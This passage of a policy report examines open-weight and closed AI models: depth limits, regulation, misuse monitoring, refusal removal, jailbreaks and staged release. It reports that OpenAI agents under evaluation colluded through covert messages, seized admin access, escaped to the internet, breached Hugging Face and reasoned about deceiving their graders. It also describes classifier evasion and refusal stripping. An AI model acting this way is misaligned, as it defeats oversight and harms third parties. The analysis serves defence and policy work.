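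Open weights allow another check that closed services can prevent. Redwood suggests measuring what a model can do without a chain of thought as an alternative to calculating its depth. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can make it answer immediately and measure the result. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, so most outsiders can't run this test on it. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test before Astra's release, but had limited time and warned that the model might have seen some of the questions in training.

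The advantage of open weights is limited to the published design. Redwood considers the greatest depth that people use in practice the most important figure to track, but nobody can learn it by downloading the model, and the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know it either. The developer could instead report the greatest depth at which the model still works well, which would be more informative than the default setting. Publishing one model's weights also reveals nothing about deeper prototypes that the developer may have kept private.

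### What a restriction can reach after release

A rule on training applies while the developer still controls the model, and some of its effects last after release. For example, a model trained to use two loops will probably not be able to use fifty effectively. In this respect, a limit on depth is harder to undo than refusal training, because someone would have to add an ability the model never learned. A model that refuses a request often already contains the information needed to answer it.

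Other people can retrofit the model with that ability, so the protection depends on how much retrofitting costs. The conversions described earlier cost between less than 1% and about 10% as much as the original training. For the largest models, most people could not afford this, but a rival developer or a government could.

A rule on publishing weights could do more about models that already have loops. For example, it could require a developer to test a model's monitorability at several times its default loop count and withhold the weights if it did poorly. A developer could also train a model on a fixed number of loops instead of a random one, which would probably make the model less useful at other loop counts. Neither measure would control the loop count someone chose on their own machine or apply to weights that were already public.

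A rule that covered only training or publication would not stop the developer of a closed model from raising the loop count after launch, but a regulator would know which company to inspect. A limit on a closed model could therefore last as long as someone kept checking the developer, whereas users of an open-weight model could remove the limit once doing so became affordable.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

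If a company downloads an open-weight model and makes it deeper, the law has to hold either the company or the original developer responsible for the result. Current laws on advanced AI mostly decide which by the amount of computing used for training.

The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on their "provider", usually the developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

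If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

If a developer trained an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a company that modified it would reach the Commission's threshold at 10²⁴ operations. Adding loops with 10% of the original computation would take 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of the threshold. If the model already had loops, the company could increase their number without any training, so it would stay below the threshold however deep it made the model.

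This conclusion follows from the threshold's wording, and the guidelines do not discuss loop counts. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a higher loop count had significantly changed a model's capabilities or systemic risk. That argument would be weak for most current open models, which improve little with extra loops, but stronger for a future model that improved a lot.

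The original developer would still have its own duties, because the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, even if they publish the weights. This duty could reasonably include testing at loop counts that other people are likely to try, though the Act does not mention such tests.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train such a model. On the most natural reading, a company does not become a frontier developer by downloading a frontier model and raising its loop count or fine-tuning it with a small fraction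 of that computing. Someone could argue that the company should also count the original training, but that fits poorly with a definition based on the computing a person has used.

The Californian law is more likely to apply when a closed developer makes the same change. A frontier developer has to publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its model. If OpenAI greatly increased the depth of a model already in use, it might have to publish a new report, depending on whether the change counted as substantial. The law has no provision specific to depth.

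New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its definitions closely follow California's, so it would probably treat these cases the same way.

A law that covered people who download a model and change its loop count would have to impose duties based on running the model above a certain depth, or on what the model can do at that depth. A regulator could apply such a rule to a commercial host, but would struggle to enforce it against someone running the model on a laptop.

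## Monitoring models in use

A rule about how people may run a model only works if someone can see how they run it. The developer of a closed model usually can, but no one can see all the use of an open-weight model, although several parties can each see some of it.

### How a developer monitors a closed model

The developer of a closed model links each request to a customer through their account. It logs requests and answers, and programs called classifiers screen them for signs of misuse. Staff investigate what the classifiers flag and suspend accounts that break the rules.

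Classifiers can block a harmful request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Spying and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Its staff can't normally read these logs, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at anything the automated systems flag, and each viewing goes into a record they can't alter.

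Accounts are the weakest part of this system because people can fake them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, then sell access in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as China. If Anthropic suspects this, it can ask users to verify their identity and ban those who fail. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

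### Research that could support biological weapons

The same report describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It doesn't claim the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

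In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military research institute, aimed to alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised where the requests came from.

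The platform's operator returned within days. It changed the software to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and tested each new version to make sure it never sent Claude a request that Claude would refuse. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. If any of the other models had open weights, the platform could have kept using them even if every developer had banned it.

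In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used the weaker Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models gave only limited help, mostly with analysing data and planning studies. This is probably the best result for monitoring among the five cases, because the safeguards reduced the help the researcher got before anyone investigated.

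The classifiers did not block the other three projects. A customer of one reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interruption, because Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic said it banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries.

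Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell a drug project from a weapons project by its content, and that developers also need to verify who their users are and keep records of what those users do. The cases support this conclusion, because Anthropic's evidence about who the users were often came from their accounts and connections rather than from the science, although outsiders can't check the cases and the conclusion suits a company that sells closed models.

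Anthropic also used the records to look for activity that its classifiers had not blocked. When it searched 30 days of use linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The developer of an open-weight model could run a similar search only on customers of its own hosting service.

### What OpenAI was not monitoring

A developer that controls a model's weights can monitor everything the model does, but doesn't always do so. OpenAI was not monitoring all of its own research when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

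According to OpenAI's technical report from that August, the company had long used programs to monitor the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but had focused much less on research workloads, which include training runs and evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated on their hacking skills, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had also turned off the cybersecurity safeguards it uses for customers.

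Other alarms did go off, but staff did not stop the agents in time. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to the hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using a store of software packages as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

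The store crashed on 4 July, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet by another route. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

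OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

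OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the programs that graded them. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the runs, and in June they chose not to. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter as much as the extra monitoring.

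### Customers who want no records

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to keep their clients' information away from other companies. Some developers of closed models offer them zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer cannot look back for patterns across requests and accounts.

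People who misuse a model can benefit from the same privacy. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking, and those customers kept reaching Claude through such services after Anthropic's bans.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from its requirement to keep 30 days of records after business customers objected and OpenAI adopted zero data retention. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default for its most capable models. Eligible businesses could temporarily use the generally available ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, without retention for their own internal work, but Anthropic could withdraw this option if they misused it.

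Anthropic plans to replace the temporary option with a system in which customers hold the logs. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a bank, for example, could keep its logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software would search recent activity for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the bank's staff, so no Anthropic employee would have to read the logs.

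This should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees, because the bank wants to catch them too. It would work less well if the customer were misusing the model, because the customer would receive the warnings. It is also unclear how well the software could connect suspicious activity across several companies that each keep their own logs. The large, regulated businesses that asked for the system are unlikely to be the worst offenders, so the loss may be small. But competition for these customers has already led Anthropic to give up some of its ability to monitor.

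### Who can see an open-weight model in use

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that developers who release a model's weights can't monitor how others deploy it, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Some of them work at Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, so this is partly a developer's description of its own position. Other parties can still see some of how the models are used.

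| Who | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Its customers' accounts, requests and answers, and the model's raw reasoning | Use on other hosts and on private machines |
| Deployer | What people do with its own product | Everyone else's use |
| Cloud provider that rents out bare machines | Who is paying and how much computing they use | Usually, what they ask the model |
| Model repository, such as Hugging Face | Downloads, and any altered versions that people upload | What happens after a download |
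| Developer | Use of any version it hosts, and what other people report | Most other use |

A host can monitor its customers in nearly the same way as a closed developer can. Amazon, for example, can require an account to use Ergo on Bedrock, log and screen requests, and suspend customers. But a customer who loses access can go to another host or download the weights.

Hosts can also misuse what they see. Anthropic alleges that over ten days, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as the work of its own Kimi models, and saved some of the exchanges to train its models. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi stored users' conversations with its MiMo models and fed them to Claude to produce training data, and that many of those conversations came through services that connect users in the United States and Europe to a range of models.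 Anthropic competes with both companies, so its account is not neutral, but it has records of the requests that reached its service. Customers who ran Kimi or MiMo on their own machines would not have exposed their data in this way.

Repositories have figures on downloads and available models that hosts don't have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the site under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop refusing requests. These numbers show a lot of interest, but they don't measure use, because one download might serve thousands of people or nobody, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly.

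Open-weight use could be monitored centrally where it passes through hosts, but downloads and hosts' traffic figures can't show how much of it does, because use on private machines leaves no central record. A model's size is a rough guide. Few people own the hardware for a model as large as Ergo, so most of its users probably depend on a host or rented machines. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing and expertise. Those groups can also avoid hosts most easily.

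Developers can learn indirectly how people use their open-weight models. If criminals abuse the version that a developer hosts, others are probably doing the same with copies hosted elsewhere. Outside researchers also report problems to developers. Mindgard, a security company, told Moonshot that it had got Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for making weapons, but had received no reply when CBS News published its article.

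Developers of closed models sometimes see signs of this use too, because people combine open and closed models. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran entirely on local machines with a different language model, presumably an open-weight one. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the software but did not affect the platform. In another case, a researcher in China used Claude to write military targeting software and connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic may well have learned more about these two projects than the developers of the local models did, but only because the projects' builders also used Claude.

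### Watermarks and fingerprints

Another way to track a model after its release is to watermark the text it writes. A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can detect. In one common design, the software uses the key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and slightly favours one half. To check a text, someone with the key counts how many of its tokens came from the favoured halves.

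In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 would come from the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose the count is 140:

z = (140 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

A result 5.7 standard deviations above the average would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts, so the text almost certainly carries the watermark.

Users of a closed service can't turn off watermarking, though they can weaken the pattern by rewriting the text. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines also control the software that chooses the tokens, so they can remove the watermarking step. If the developer publishes the key as part of that software, people could also add the watermark to text the model never wrote. A developer could instead train the model to produce the pattern without special software. Tse and colleagues warn that people can remove this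 kind of watermark too, by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how they run it.

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than the text it produces. For example, a developer could train a model to give a particular odd answer to a prompt that nobody would normally type, then send that prompt to a service it suspects of running the model. Someone with the weights of two models can also compare them directly, because a fine-tuned copy usually remains similar to the original. Such tests could reveal that a host is breaking a licence, or that customers are getting a different model from the one they paid for.

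Fingerprints are hard to maintain for similar reasons. Further training may erase the unusual answer that serves as the fingerprint, and a host that knows the prompt that triggers it can block that prompt. Outsiders can't send test prompts to a model on a private machine. A fingerprint that survives identifies only the model, so finding the person who used it still requires a host's records or other evidence. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for any harm.

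### Monitoring without the developer's help

A company that runs an open-weight model can monitor it without the developer's permission. The company can read the raw chain of thought, decide how long to keep its logs and add any classifiers. The banks that advised Anthropic wanted to keep the logs in their own storage and have their own staff review the warnings. A bank could do both by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

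However, the bank would have to build or buy software to detect misuse, and it would see only its own users. If an attacker carried out each step of a plan through a different company, no company would see the whole plan. A closed developer that served all of them might see it if it kept records.

Open weights also help when a closed model's safeguards block legitimate work. After the break-in, Hugging Face needed to work out how the attackers had carried it out. According to CBS News, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Claude Fable misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help.

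As in biology, the classifiers had difficulty distinguishing legitimate users from attackers, because someone investigating an attack has to study the same code as someone planning one. Advance verification, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, can reduce the problem, but an organisation that has just been attacked may not have time to apply. With open-weight models, Hugging Face could start work without convincing another company that it was the victim.

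## Enforcing safety settings after release

Hugging Face avoided the safeguards on closed models by switching to models it could run itself, and an attacker could do the same. A developer can add safeguards to the software around a model, train the model to behave safely, leave gaps in its knowledge, or restrict its use through a licence. How much protection remains after the switch depends on which of these methods the developer used.

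| Where the setting is | Example | What happens when someone else runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the model | A filter that blocks requests for malware, a limit on requests per hour, a default loop count | The new operator decides whether to have it |
| In trained behaviour | A refusal to write malware | It comes with the weights, but the operator can remove it |
| In what the model never learned | Ignorance of dangerous virology | It lasts until someone trains the model on the missing material or puts that material in the prompt |
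| In the licence | A ban on military use | It still applies in law, but the developer has to find the offender and go to court |

Casper and colleagues think it can be very useful for developers to publish filters alongside their weights. A host that wants to prevent abuse can then install the filters without building its own.

Some standard software licences, such as the MIT licence, don't ban any particular uses. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and did the same with its successor, GLM-5.3. The licence would therefore give Z.ai no grounds to act against someone who used either model for hacking.

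The other two kinds of setting come with the weights, but they differ a great deal in how long they last.

### How long trained refusals last

Refusal training usually leaves the relevant knowledge in the model, and people can remove the refusals quickly and cheaply. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The maker of one refusal-removal tool said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The Irish Times carried the investigation as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

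Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for another purpose. Standard tests often miss this damage. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own customer records, for example, would need to check afterwards that the model still refuses the requests it should.

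Testing whether a published model refuses harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could get from it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not change the weights.

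A developer learns more by removing the refusals itself before release and testing what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Google told the Financial Times that all open models have the known problem that their refusals can be removed, and that it rigorously evaluates its own models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't release models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk.

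Refusals are still useful when people run a model unaltered. A student who asks such a model for something dangerous out of curiosity will probably get a refusal and may go no further. But the student could also download a copy that someone else has altered, which takes no more skill than downloading the original.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some developers screen the training data and discard documents on dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, so that the model can't provide that information. The screening has to happen before training starts because most of what models learn comes from the first and longest stage of training, and information is hard to remove afterwards.

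The most encouraging results come from Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who in 2025 trained models on data after filtering out material related to biological threats. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. The models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning intended to teach them the missing material. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after the model has processed a small batch of examples. O'Brien also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, so it is not an independent judgement of this work.

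OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues tested the model in 2025 and found the filtering ineffective. It's hard to say why the two results differ, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. The details of the filter may matter a great deal. Larger models may also need stricter filtering if they can learn more from the few dangerous documents that get through, but researchers don't yet know whether they can.

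Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. It would be particularly awkward for hacking, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything useful to attackers would probably end up with a poor programming assistant.

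Even successful filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Someone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine, and the developer can't block the search. A model without this knowledge might be worse at finding the right documents, since human experts search their own fields better than other people do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

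Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material might not recognise malicious use. If so, filtering its training data could weaken the model's refusals while limiting what it knows. This would matter most on a hosted service, where refusals are harder to remove. A developer could reduce the problem there by adding a separate filter that recognises dangerous requests.

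Mistakes in filtering training data are expensive to correct because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through, and then have to retrain the model from the beginning. The developer might also find that the model has inferred something dangerous from documents that were individually harmless. Language models can combine scattered facts this way, but nobody can yet predict when they will.

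### Training a model to resist tampering

After a model has learned something dangerous, developers can also try to train it to forget the material, which researchers call unlearning, or to resist attempts to bring the dangerous behaviour back. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safety setting by altering the model.

One approach is to simulate attacks during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model for harmful purposes, sees how well that works, and adjusts the original so that the same attack is less effective. After many rounds, the model should be harder to alter in that way. But developers have usually trained against only a narrow range of attacks, and a model that resists one kind may still be vulnerable to another.

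To measure tamper resistance, testers fine-tune the protected model on harmful examples and count the training steps until the unwanted behaviour or ability returns. They also check whether the protection has made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The measured resistance depends heavily on the testers' choices, such as which examples they use and how far each step moves the weights, so a weak attack can make a model seem more resistant than it is.

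According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning has repeatedly undone standard safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Defences designed to resist tampering do better, but when people other than their inventors attacked them, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer have tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, which sounds far more impressive than resistance to 300 steps. Part of the difference comes from counting examples instead of steps, since 300 steps with 32 examples in each batch would cover 9,600 examples. The rest may arise because inventors tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence.

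The same caution applies to data filtering. O'Brien's models withstood thousands of steps in the researchers' own tests, which aren't directly comparable with the outside attacks that other defences withstood for several hundred steps. There is still good reason to expect filtering to last longer. Fine-tuning can quickly restore access to knowledge that unlearning has only hidden, but a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it from scratch.

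Thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that such an attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It would cost more on a model the size of Ergo, but anyone who can run a model that large could probably afford it. The attacker's main difficulty might be finding good training material on the missing subject. Researchers don't know how much protection this difficulty offers, and it probably varies by subject.

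Combining defences could help. O'Brien and colleagues found that some unlearning methods stopped a model from answering dangerous questions even when the prompt contained the relevant documents. Filtering alone could not do this. But tampering could undo those methods. As of 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no defence that both blocked the use of supplied documents and withstood fine-tuning.

### Releasing a model in stages

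If safety settings are hard to repair after release, a developer has reason to look for problems before it publishes the weights. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group or offers the model only through its own service. It watches how people use the model, improves the safeguards and then decides whether to publish the weights.

Ordinary testing may miss problems that appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A closed developer can still restrict the model if it discovers such an ability after release, whereas an open-weight developer can do so only if it discovers the ability before releasing the weights.

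Z.ai said on 14 August 2026 that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and strengthen its controls, then released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

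The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result is plausible because two weeks is a short time to retrain and retest a model.

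Two weeks also gave the partners with early access little time. Anthropic had announced its own hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those defenders had been working for about four months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so Anthropic's restricted release probably did more to prepare the world for GLM-5.3 than Z.ai's delay did.

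A developer that wants a longer intermediate stage has several technical options:

- It can offer fine-tuning through its own service before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that it should leave customers free to choose their training examples at this stage, so that it can see what people will try once they have the weights.
- It can publish some of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. Users then can't run the whole model without the developer. In a looped model, a developer that kept the looped layers would also keep control of the loop count. But the two sides have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.
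- It can lock the model to approved chips. This requires specialised, secure hardware that many potential users don't have.
- It can publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion.

For now, the simplest and most practical stage is to run the model as a closed service for a while before releasing the weights. This gives the developer the most information if it is prepared to act on what it finds, including by keeping the weights private. Announcing a fixed two-week delay makes it harder to act, because customers and competitors then expect the release.

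### Withdrawing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and users got the safer model without having to do anything.

OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. If someone found a serious flaw in that model, OpenAI could remove the model's page from Hugging Face and ask hosts to stop offering it. Most hosts would probably cooperate, and the model would become harder to find. But copies people had already downloaded would still work, and the Apache licence lets people go on sharing them.

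OpenAI could also publish a corrected version. Hosts would have good reason to adopt it, especially if it was better in other ways, so ordinary users might soon get it. But anyone who wanted the flaw could keep the old copy. A correction therefore works fairly well for a flaw that harms the model's own users, as in the GPT-4o case, and badly for one that helps people harm others.

A developer's power to replace a closed model is a disadvantage for customers who are satisfied with the current version, as some were before the GPT-4o update. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can test each new version before adopting it, and can keep the old one indefinitely.

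The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accounts for how little a developer can do after publishing weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages open-weight developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

### Jailbreaks of closed models

People also bypass the safeguards on closed models with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. Skilled groups have jailbroken even the most advanced closed models. If safeguards fail on both kinds of model, it may seem unfair to criticize open models for having safeguards that people can remove.

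A jailbreak of a closed model works until the developer notices it and changes the filters or retrains the model, but someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model has a permanently altered copy. Even an ordinary jailbreak lasts longer on an open-weight model, because it will always work on the version it was written for.

Each person who wants to jailbreak a closed model has to find a prompt that still works and risks losing their account. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and share the modified model with thousands of others who couldn't have done it themselves. Jailbreaks can also make answers worse. The public jailbreaks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 often reduced the useful detail in its responses.

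Fasano and colleagues found that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 at least 64% of the time never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This suggests that a closed developer can stop the easy attacks, which are the ones most people would try. It doesn't show that nobody can jailbreak Claude, because the researchers used simple techniques and Anthropic knows its own defences well.

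The objection is stronger for closed models that customers can fine-tune. Researchers have removed safeguards from such models through the developers' own fine-tuning services, and developers can't yet reliably detect disguised harmful training examples. In the short term, the customer gets much the same result as someone who alters an open-weight model. However, the developer can delete the altered version when it discovers the problem, and the customer has no copy to pass on.

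Closed developers are therefore better able to fix problems after release, but only if they find the problems and act on them. A company that ignored reports of jailbreaks, or kept filters weak to avoid annoying customers, would lose much of this advantage.

### What GLM-5.2 shows about developers' choices

An open-weight model may have weak safeguards at release, before anyone has tampered with it. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

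CAISI got a more mixed result in July 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks, of up to 300 turns each, that had no openly malicious framing and required it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

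The two evaluations are consistent if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on how people describe what they want. Z.ai evidently trained the model to refuse people who announce bad intentions, but not the work itself. Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly all of that work, but refusing all of it would have made GLM-5.2 useless to security staff who write attacks to test their own systems.

Z.ai could have chosen differently and still released an open-weight model. It could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more hacking tasks before publishing the weights. It also sells access to the model through its own service, where it could screen requests as a closed developer does. Other open-weight developers have made different choices. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese open-weight models, but many more than the American closed models.

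The comparison with American models exaggerates the role of refusal training. CAISI tested those models through their developers' services, with filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each model encounter, but it can't separate the effects of training and filters. To do that, CAISI would have to test the closed models' refusals with the filters off.

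Openness may still influence how strictly developers train their models to refuse requests. Stricter refusals annoy legitimate customers whether a model is open or closed, but an open-weight developer gets less in return, because someone can remove the protection in ten minutes, whereas it lasts in a closed model. It would be understandable if Z.ai decided that stricter training wasn't worth the complaints. That reasoning doesn't apply to the filters on Z.ai's own service, because customers can't remove them. Z.ai could tighten those filters at any time, but the change wouldn't affect anyone running a downloaded copy.

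## The difference openness makes at a given level of capability

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open-weight models and other tools. Even a model that refuses nothing may add little risk if the same help was already available. Marginal risk separates the effect of openness from the effect of capability, since a closed model that can write attack software is dangerous too.

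### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a new open-weight model can complete 30 of 100 hacking tasks. The table uses invented numbers to compare it with four alternatives an attacker might use.

| What the attacker already has | Tasks completed | Tasks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 10 | 20 |
| An older open-weight model | 22 | 8 |
| A leading closed model that refuses most of the tasks | 5 | 25 |
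| The same closed model, jailbroken | 40 | 0 |

A release should be compared with the best option a particular attacker already has. A beginner who can't jailbreak a closed model would probably otherwise use the older open-weight model, so the release adds 8 tasks to what the beginner can do. A skilled group with a working jailbreak gains no new abilities, but a developer can no longer read its requests or close its account.

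Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a large cumulative increase. If five open-weight models in a row each add 8 tasks, each increase looks modest, but together they add 40 tasks.

How much Z.ai's GLM-5.3 added to attackers' capabilities also depends on which model it is compared with. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. GLM-5.3 adds nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had offered that model only to selected defenders, so few attackers could have used it. The release did add something compared with models that attackers could already get. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while the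 older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of those tasks.

### How far open models lag behind

How long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones affects which baseline applies. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for single models are less certain than the average. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but Epoch's margin of error runs from about 148 to 159, a wider range than the 8-point gap.

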